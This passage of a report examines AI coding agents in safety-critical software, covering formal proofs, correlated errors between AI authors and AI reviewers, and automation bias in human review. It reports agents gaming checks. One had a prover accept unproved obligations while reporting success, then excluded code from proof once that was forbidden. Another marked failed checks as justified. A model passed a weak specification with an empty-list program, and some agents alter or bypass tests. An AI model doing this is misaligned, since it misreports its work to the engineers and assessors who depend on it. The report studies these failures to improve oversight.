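The other defect was in an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Once two computers share a secret, each derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in an order the standard sets. The agent swapped the second and third items. The opening handshake still worked because it doesn't use the derived keys. The program failed when it exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, because the two had derived different keys. The proof didn't cover the order because nobody had stated it as a property to prove.

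Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the defect, because both copies would have made the same swap, derived matching keys and communicated normally.

The successful checks used information the agent had not produced: official test vectors in one case and another team's program in the other. A new flight-control function usually has neither. The nearest equivalent is a test whose expected result an engineer works out from the requirement, which is a reason to keep some requirement-based tests even where DO-333 would let a proof replace them. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that a proof would fail if a field were swapped.

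### Agents that weaken the check

An agent can also get past a prover by changing what the prover has to prove. In an early version of another post-quantum scheme, Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, so it had the prover accept them without proof and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Philipp relies on instructions and review to control such exclusions. He says an automatic ban would be wrong because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK.

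*Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a similar case in AdaCore's trial translation of the OpenUxAS drone software. When the agent failed to prove much of its code free of run-time errors, it added annotations declaring the failed checks justified. Some of the checks had failed because the agent had copied bugs from the original C++, including one that could give a sensor's field of view a nearly infinite or negative width. Tests that compared the new code with the old could not reveal this bug because both versions had it. The failed proof revealed it only because an engineer did not accept the annotations.

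Controlling SPARK's "assume" instruction is not enough, because an agent can also exclude code from the proof or justify failed checks. A script can list every use of these features, but the list has to be short enough for an engineer to read properly.

### What verifier feedback adds

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rules out certifying unreviewed AI code. It also measures how much a verifier's feedback helps an agent. In the FORGE pipeline, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java, and other software translates the code into formal models for three verifiers. Dafny checks each step of the controller against a contract, FDR4 searches its possible behaviour for deadlocks, and Isabelle proves that it can always take another step and that certain conditions always hold. When a check fails, the agent receives instructions for correcting the code.

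The team tried this on three published designs: a ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs were about 220 to 620 lines long.

| Feedback to the agent | Runs | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and translation errors only | 15 | 0 |
| Compiler, translation and verifier errors | 15 | 15, within two or three iterations |

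The feedback clearly helps the agent satisfy the verifiers, but it is less clear how much safer it made the programs. All ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle rejected a controller because its final "finished" mode had no operation. The researchers call this behaviour benign in the Java program, and the fix was to add an idle step. Failures like these prevent a proof but would not necessarily have caused an accident.

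The pipeline originally generated some obligations that consisted only of "true". The verifiers passed them, so the first attempt would have counted as a success. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates that generate the obligations and added an audit that checks for Dafny contracts or Isabelle conditions with no content. The audit found none in the reported runs, but it checks only for those two patterns, so an obligation that required very little would pass the audit.

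A bigger limitation is that all three formal models come from the generated Java. If the agent wrote the wrong obstacle-avoidance distance for the underwater vehicle, the contract extracted from the code would probably contain the same error. The pipeline separately checks that some piece of code is marked as implementing each requirement, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't catch incorrect implementations. They present it as an advantage that developers never have to read the formal models, but somebody on an avionics project would have to, because DO-333 credit depends on a review of the formal specification against the requirement.

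### Specifications that are too weak

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a small example of a proof that succeeds against a poor specification. The function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The AI-written postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+", so the proof didn't cover them.

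A model can also exploit a weakness in a specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), one specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required that a number be in the result if and only if it was in the input and appeared once in the result. The model submitted a program that always returns an empty list. With an empty list, both sides of that condition are false for every number, so the condition holds and the proof checker accepts the program.

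Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little an accepted proof can cover. Following another team's published method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten Dafny solutions to each of 164 programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as whether loops end, but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Of all 1,640 solutions, 1,270 passed a strict test suite, so at least 355 of the accepted ones failed it.

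These figures don't show the best that Opus could do, because the example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either. The researchers' own pipeline requires every proved component to refer to its specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the pipeline's fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though faulty tests or errors in translation may explain some of the failures. On one of the sets, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 41% of them also passed a check of the specification itself. That check includes running the postcondition on known wrong answers to see whether it rejects them.

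Showing a model the code can make its specification worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests, along with the requirement for each. They did not tell the models that the programs were faulty. A specification that matched the requirement should have made the proof fail.

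Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications let no bugs through, because they were malformed or the proof failed. But depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the faulty programs passed verification. In more than half of those cases the specification contained the same bug as the program, and in the rest it was too vague to expose the bug.

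The results for correct programs show why a high pass rate can mislead. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, 37% of its specifications led to a successful proof, compared with 25% when it also saw the requirement, partly because specifications based on the requirement were harder to prove. Letting GPT-5.5 revise its specifications after verifier feedback raised its successes on correct programs from 110 to 166 out of 500, but its successes on faulty programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251. Verifier feedback is a good guide for revising code against a fixed specification, such as the SPARK contract for the rate limiter, but a poor one for revising the specification itself, since one way to make a proof succeed is to describe whatever the code does.

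Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current models may do better. The study's automatic classification also agreed only moderately with human judgement. A project can avoid much of the risk by having somebody write the postcondition from the requirement, without seeing the code, and having the agent add only the loop invariants.

An audit for empty obligations would catch few of these problems. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failures in AI-written Dafny programs into 60 specifications that were too weak, 51 that could not be verified and 4 that were trivial.

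Writing good specifications by hand takes time. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) spent about two person-weeks on each of two control modules from Scania trucks, including showing that the existing code met the specification. For a module that monitors steering fluid, they wrote 271 lines of specification for 88 lines of C. The written requirements were so poor that they had to study the existing code to resolve ambiguities. That is impossible for a new function, which has no existing code, and for an old one it risks copying a bug into the specification. In Philipp's comparison an agent wrote the contracts, so his saving may not apply to a project where people write them.

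### What remains outside the proof

A specification usually describes a function's result and leaves out much of what the function does to produce it. Amilon and colleagues point out that C code can meet its functional contract and still call a function in another module that it should not call. They wrote a separate checker for such rules, partly because earlier AI-written code had broken them. In a preliminary trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a gearbox safety module that passed this checker, the functional proof and the coding-rule check. The steering-fluid module it wrote passed the separate checker, but the prover timed out on the functional proof.

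Code that nobody tried to prove correct is another source of defects. In a June presentation, Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof checker, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so it doesn't by itself show that other programs can read the compressed files. One of Philipp's signature schemes has a similar proof that it accepts the signatures it produces.

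A programmer then had a Claude agent attack the new library with 105 million test inputs, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it crashed the archive reader, which had no proofs, with a 156-byte file that listed an enormous size for its data. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime added a small number to a huge one and the sum wrapped around, much like the subtraction in the faulty rate limiter.

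Verified software written by people has the same weakness. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in formally verified cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code that the proofs didn't cover. One caused real decryption failures in the Signal messaging protocol.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about the calling code. In AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), published three months after the OpenUxAS trial, an agent working by itself took about four hours to prove that a rover's position estimator was free of run-time errors. That is a large improvement, but the proof assumes that the estimator's inputs stay within stated limits. The estimator's output becomes its next input, and the estimator runs 13 times between position fixes. The engineer and the agent could not prove that the values stay within the limits over those 13 steps, and a testing tool showed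 that one statement they needed for a proof was false. The engineer decided to guard two unproved conditions with run-time checks. In a real vehicle, somebody would have to decide what the software should do when a check fails.

If a tool translates the code before the proof, the project also has to trust the translation. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, reports that hax, a tool that translates Rust programs for proof, can distort them in the process. Wei and colleagues say that their translation is repeatable and traceable, but that nobody has yet shown that the formal models mean the same as the Java. They describe showing this, and qualifying the tools to DO-178C or IEC 61508, as substantial future work. Until then, they say, a human engineer has to examine FORGE's evidence before relying on it.

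A proof that relies on compiled code can be invalid even when the proof checker accepts it. Lean lets users settle a proof step by running compiled code and trusting the answer. For one string operation, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled code gave the whole original string. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to give a very short invalid proof of the theorem. The error was outside Lean's kernel, and Lean listed the compiled step among the proof's assumptions. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

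Several independently written kernels can check the same Lean proof. This protects against a bug in one kernel, but not against a false assumption that all of them are set to accept. A project should therefore reject any proof that relies on an assumption it has not approved. Philipp's collection also depends on an ordinary GCC-based compiler to produce the machine code after the proof.

Functional proofs don't cover timing either. In cryptography, the time a program takes can reveal a secret key. Philipp used two testing tools to look for such leaks and made their results a pass-or-fail check for the agent, but he doesn't count this as proof. Checking whether the rate limiter always finishes within its time step requires a separate analysis of the compiled code on the aircraft's own processor.

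## Whether an AI checker fails where the AI author fails

Where no proof covers the code, a project depends on reviews and tests. If a model wrote the code, the cheapest reviewer is another model or another copy of the same one. But a second check adds little if it misses the same defects as the first, which is why standards for critical software require independence. DO-178C requires it for more objectives at higher software levels. IEEE 1012, a verification standard, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer (Sion and April, 2026, *Who Verifies the Builder?*).

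The committees behind those standards had people and companies in mind. With language models, a project could mean at least four things by independence:

- **Separate context:** the same model checks the code in a new session, without the author's conversation, notes or tests.
- **Separate model:** a different model checks the code.
- **Separate provider:** the checking model comes from a different company.
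- **Separate incentives:** the checker gains nothing when the code passes, and the author's software can't configure the checker or stop it early.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article, points out that two organisations can meet all three IEEE conditions and still license the same model. Using models from different providers may not help much either, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public code.

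### Separately written programs that failed together

The classic evidence on this question is an experiment with human programmers, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and using the majority's output, on the assumption that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. The experiment tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

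Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of those cases.

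Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch mistakes peculiar to one person but miss misconceptions that people share. If so, the defects that reach a late check are the ones a second author would also have introduced. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had warned that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, but had not called it useless.

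In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and in different languages.

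Majority voting among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But that average overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. The worst 5% of the three-program groups each failed 419 times, most likely because two of the three programs got the same circle wrong.

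*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on a wider range of tasks. It compared the solutions that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted values, the share rose to 72%. The faulty 16-bit rate limiter fails on such inputs. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model.

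### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose one check misses a fraction *a* of defects and another misses a fraction *b*. The fraction that both miss is:

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same defects. If each check misses 10% of defects, the product *ab* is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If the checks are independent, 1% of defects would get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

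Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks have nothing in common, because some defects are hard for any check to find. Suppose half of all defects are easy and neither check ever misses one, while each check misses 20% of the hard half, or 10% of all defects. Even if their misses among the hard defects are unrelated, 4% of that half will get past both checks. That is 2% of all defects, twice the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all defects.

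Ghanem hypothesizes that a language model tends not to flag the kinds of flaws it tends to write, because it treats them as normal. He reports no experiment of his own. If he is right, a checker's overall miss rate is a poor guide to how well it will check code from a similar model. For example, a checker that misses 10% of defects overall might miss 40% of those in code its own model wrote.

### A test of fresh contexts and another provider

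In October 2026 Sion and April reported a study of checking AI-written code in a separate context and with a model from a separate provider. They fixed the main hypotheses and methods in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, each from a specification with ten requirements and a few visible tests. It also wrote its own tests and revised its work for up to five rounds. A second copy of Sonnet, in a fresh context, then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. In a parallel condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times per service.

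They used 46 seeded faults to score the tests, each a small change to a correct reference program that the visible tests didn't catch. They wrote the faults for the documents service themselves, and models from Mistral and Alibaba wrote those for the other two services.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | Average | False oracles, share of tests |
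|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider's model, fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The fresh copy of Sonnet did better than the author on 11 faults and worse on one, with the other 34 tied. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The faults on which it did better were mostly in subtle behaviour that the author had programmed correctly but never tested. In the documents service, for example, a retried payment must not charge the user twice, even if the retry comes from a new login session. The author's code handled this correctly, but its tests would not have failed if somebody later broke it.

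Some of the gain may come from extra work rather than the fresh context. Unlike the author, the second copy also saw altered versions of the program that its first tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them.

GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Sonnet on 13 faults and better on none. Comparing a single pair of models doesn't separate the effect of changing provider from that of changing to a model weaker at this task. GPT-5.5 also used only about half as many tokens.

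False oracles, the tests that reject correct behaviour, were rare but mattered. Most of them demanded something that the specification left open, such as accepting a password made of characters that the system can't encode. Of the 323 tests from the AI verifiers that had seemed invalid, 282 did so because of a fault in the researchers' own test harness. It called every test without arguments, so any test that expected arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference. A gate that blocked release whenever a test failed would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the fresh Sonnet's 15 runs, and still in eight after the researchers fixed the harness.

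They discovered the harness fault because Sonnet, as the author, rejected complaints about its program and correctly explained why the tests were failing. The conclusions held when they rescored the results with the harness working. The detection rates over all fault trials were about 96% for the fresh Sonnet, 87% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for the author.

A bigger limitation for this question is that every final program was correct, so there were no errors by the author for a checker to miss. The seeded faults came from people and from other models. The results show how thoroughly each set of tests covers a specification, but not whether Sonnet, in a fresh context, overlooks its own mistakes. In the equipment loans service, the author and the fresh copy caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

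### Checking errors that the author really made

Shared errors are common in harder tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote engineering simulations and checked their own results. In 71 (28.5%) of the failed cases, the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. The agents had no separate checker, and one working from a fresh context might have caught some of the errors.

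Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did use separate reviewers on an author's real errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, each drafted solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running the code, and returned a final version.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
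|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

The other company's model was the better reviewer only when it was also the stronger programmer, which suggests that separation is not what matters most. Ten faulty drafts are too few to say much about Claude's blind spots, but both reviewers left seven of the ten unrepaired. The 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke are a good reason for Sion and April's rule that a verifier should report defects and never fix them.

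Different models can still complement each other. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, with five planted errors in each. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may simply come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

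Song's counts also allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.3. The estimate is shaky because an automatic matcher was used to identify which errors a review had found, nobody checked its results by hand, and the errors were again planted.

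### Correlated errors across models

Most measurements of correlated errors come from tasks other than checking code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

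Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If two code reviewers each missed 10% of defects and their errors had the same correlation, about 6% of defects would get past both. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

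People seem to be more independent of one another than AI models are, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three models are old, but if the trend Kim and colleagues found continues, newer ones may be more alike.

In Hossain and colleagues' data, the strong models' errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. By the formula, a strong and a weak model would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong ones. A project could therefore miss fewer defects by choosing a weaker model as the reviewer, but its engineers would spend more time settling disagreements, because the weak model is wrong about a third of the time.

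### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also recognise its own code and rate it more favourably, though the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias on coding tasks, and it was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that judges favoured related models in most of the pairs it tested. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models preferred model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

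Much of a model's preference for its own code may come from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Haiku's about 64% of the time on the same pairs. Haiku strongly preferred documented code. After the researchers gave all the code a uniform style, no judge's self-preference was statistically significant. A project can similarly remove comments and reformat code before an AI review, which also removes any false assurances in the comments. This may not remove the bias entirely. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words reduced self-preference in judgements of text, but that the bias returned when they tried to remove all stylistic differences.

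An AI reviewer's bias towards its own code is probably a smaller danger than errors that both the AI author and the AI reviewer miss. Hiding who wrote the rate limiter doesn't help if the reviewer fails to detect the error in subtracting two 16-bit values.

### When tests become targets

An agent that works until all the tests pass has an incentive to satisfy the tests, whether or not its code meets the requirement. In the studies that Sion and April review, capable agents generally come to pass nearly all the visible tests but still fail hidden tests of the same specification, and the gap grows with the size of the program. When the tests contradict the specification, agents often alter or bypass the tests. The agents that weakened their own proof obligations behaved similarly. Sion and April saw none of this in their own study, where the services were small and the specifications precise.

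A separate AI reviewer gives no protection if it has the same incentive as the author, for example because its developers reward it for approved changes. It also gives none if the authoring agent can rerun it until it approves. Sion and April therefore keep the verifier's tests hidden from the author. When a test fails, the author receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violates, but not the test itself. Each report still reveals a little about the hidden tests, which is one reason to limit the number of rounds, and their study allowed three.

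### What a project can claim, and how to measure the rest

A project can already document separate contexts, hidden tests and separate incentives, and an assessor can confirm them by inspecting the prompts, access rights and logs. Giving the verifier the requirement also matters. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code can do no more than check the code against itself.

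A project can't claim today that two language models miss defects independently, even if they come from different companies, so it should not multiply their miss rates. Two checks can't both miss more defects than the better one misses alone, so a cautious assessor would accept only the better check's miss rate unless the correlation had been measured. Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of defects would then count as missing 10% together, not 1%. The case for independence is stronger for conventional analysers and proof checkers, within the defects they cover, because they don't use a language model to judge what looks normal.

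Ghanem proposes measuring independence by giving the checker defects that the AI author actually made and comparable defects from other sources, then dividing the miss rate on the author's defects by the miss rate on the others. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker is weaker on this author's mistakes. A checker that misses 30% of the author's defects and 10% of the others would score 3. The project should calculate the ratio separately for each type of defect, because a checker might be independent of the author on overflows but not on misread requirements. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

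Sion and April measured only the second of those miss rates, on seeded faults. The first is harder to measure when the AI author makes few mistakes. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 200 defects of each kind. If the author gets 2% of functions wrong, it has to write about 10,000 functions to produce 200 defects, and somebody has to find them without relying on the checker under test. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records rarely show which model a reviewing product uses, so they can't easily supply the missing data. The paper calls for a controlled benchmark that compares reviewers using the same model as the author, related models and independent ones.

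Even a good benchmark could only show that a correlation is moderate or low. Long before language models, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software. Joint failures at those rates are so rare that no practical amount of testing would produce enough of them to measure how often they occur.

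## How well people review AI-written code

Full verification depends heavily on engineers finding errors in a model's code by reading it. Analysers and tests catch some defects even when the review is careless, but the reviewer may be the only check against a misread requirement or a wrong assumption about the calling code.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less carefully for errors in it. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Complacency is a related lapse, in which people doing several tasks at once stop watching the automated one closely. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*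 (2010), found that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always correct.

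Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so knowing that it was fallible did not make them check it.

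Even so, the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aided group's remaining errors were concentrated in events where the aid failed.

Safety standards often call for a second person, but that may not help much with this kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events (omission errors) and to follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which makes it a partial exception to the review's conclusion.

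Watching gauges is very different from reading code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment somewhat closer to code review, in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In code review, rejecting an agent's function usually takes much more effort than approving it.

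### Experiments with programmers

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled certain passages as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Each of these passages carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so any difference came from the label alone.

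Reviewers spent longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line passage they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. Many said they also read it more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't support this. Closer reading normally shortens the jumps between the points where the eyes rest, and these jumps were as long as on unlabelled code. The researchers had planted faults but did not count how many each person found, so the extra time may still have helped.

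Twelve of the 32 looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be right and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A trusting reviewer might approve the rate limiter for its tidy branches without considering the 16-bit subtraction.

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The researchers judged 48.8% of 2,013 actions to be biased, and they were significantly more likely to judge an action biased if it involved a language model. A common bias was preferring a suggestion because of who or what made it. The researchers assessed people's reasoning and didn't count defects in the resulting code.

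In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers who work with AI reported reviewing other developers' code less, which the paper links to greater trust in AI-written code than in code written by people. The interviews in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest that developers used to think about security while writing code and now do so mainly when reviewing it. The developers trusted AI-written security code about as much as routine template code, although a mistake in the security code could do far more harm.

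The best evidence on how many defects reviewers find comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Some reviewers worked alone, and others started from a review by GPT-4. Both groups found a median of 50% of the faults. The AI reviews had already identified 42% on average, so the developers who received them added very little. They also saved no time.

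In an early experiment by Perry and colleagues, summarised in *From Preventive to Reactive*, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Much better models have since replaced that assistant, so the first finding is a poor guide to how secure AI-assisted code is today. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because it depends on people as well as on the model.

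None of these experiments tested engineers of safety-critical software reviewing AI-written code under DO-178C or ISO 26262. Khojah and Tufano's participants were general software developers, and Skitka's were undergraduates. Safety engineers may well do better because they have checklists, detailed requirements and more time, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

### Why reviewers miss defects

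AI-written code usually looks competent, so reviewers rarely see the clumsiness they have long taken as a sign of a careless author. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that good structure and fluent explanations can make code seem more reliable than it is. Some participants in Khojah and colleagues' study were suspicious of AI-labelled code that looked strangely complex. The faulty rate limiter is short, conventional and easy to read, so it would not give them that reason for suspicion.

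Rarity also makes errors harder to find. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 faults in about 3,000 lines, or one every 63 lines, and reviewers working alone still missed half. If a model gets one in 100 ten-line functions wrong, its code will contain one fault every 1,000 lines. None of the studies above varied the number of faults, so the size of this effect in code review is unknown.

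If reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, that could cancel much of the benefit of a better model. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 100 of 2,000 functions wrong and reviewers miss 20% of the faulty ones, so 20 get through. A better model gets only 20 wrong, but reviewers now see so few faults that they miss 60% of them, and 12 get through. The better model makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past review falls by only 40%.

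Anchoring means that the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the lines it had already mentioned. Together they covered 371 different lines, while reviewers who worked without one covered 484. Code can have the same effect. An engineer who first reads `diff = u - y` will probably check whether the branches use `diff` correctly, but is more likely to ask whether the difference fits after first working out what should happen at the two ends of the range.

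Loss of skill is a slower problem. Otten and colleagues warn that engineers who rely on generation tools may lose domain knowledge and the habit of critical thinking. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which learners who delegated coding to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension. It also cites work suggesting that people may not notice their skills declining. The effect seems to depend on how people use the tool. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied competitive programmers' practice records. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among most of them, but not among those on the rosters of two elite international contests. Yao inferred AI use from patterns in the records, and the finding is only a correlation. A safety project would need to know how experienced reviewers' skills change over years, but none of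 this work followed such reviewers for that long.

### Reading 20,000 lines

An agent can also write more code than people can read. A large industrial case study published by CMCrossroads recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for less than an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

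If an agent writes 20,000 lines, one reviewer working at 400 lines an hour needs 50 hours. That is 50 sessions of the maximum size or 100 of the recommended size, which would take 25 to 50 working days at two sessions a day. Other practitioners recommend 100 to 200 lines an hour, and at that rate the review would take 100 to 200 hours. Tracing each line to a Level A requirement could take even longer.

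Projects rarely had this problem when people wrote the code. At the Level A rate quoted earlier, a team of 20 produces 60 to 240 lines a day, which one reviewer can read in well under an hour. If an agent writes 20,000 lines in a week, the same reviewer needs five to ten weeks to read them.

Assessors can check a project's review records against the same figures. If one engineer approved all 20,000 lines in less than 20 hours, the average speed was above 1,000 lines an hour, and the project shouldn't rely on that review.

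### The "Competence Shadow" paper

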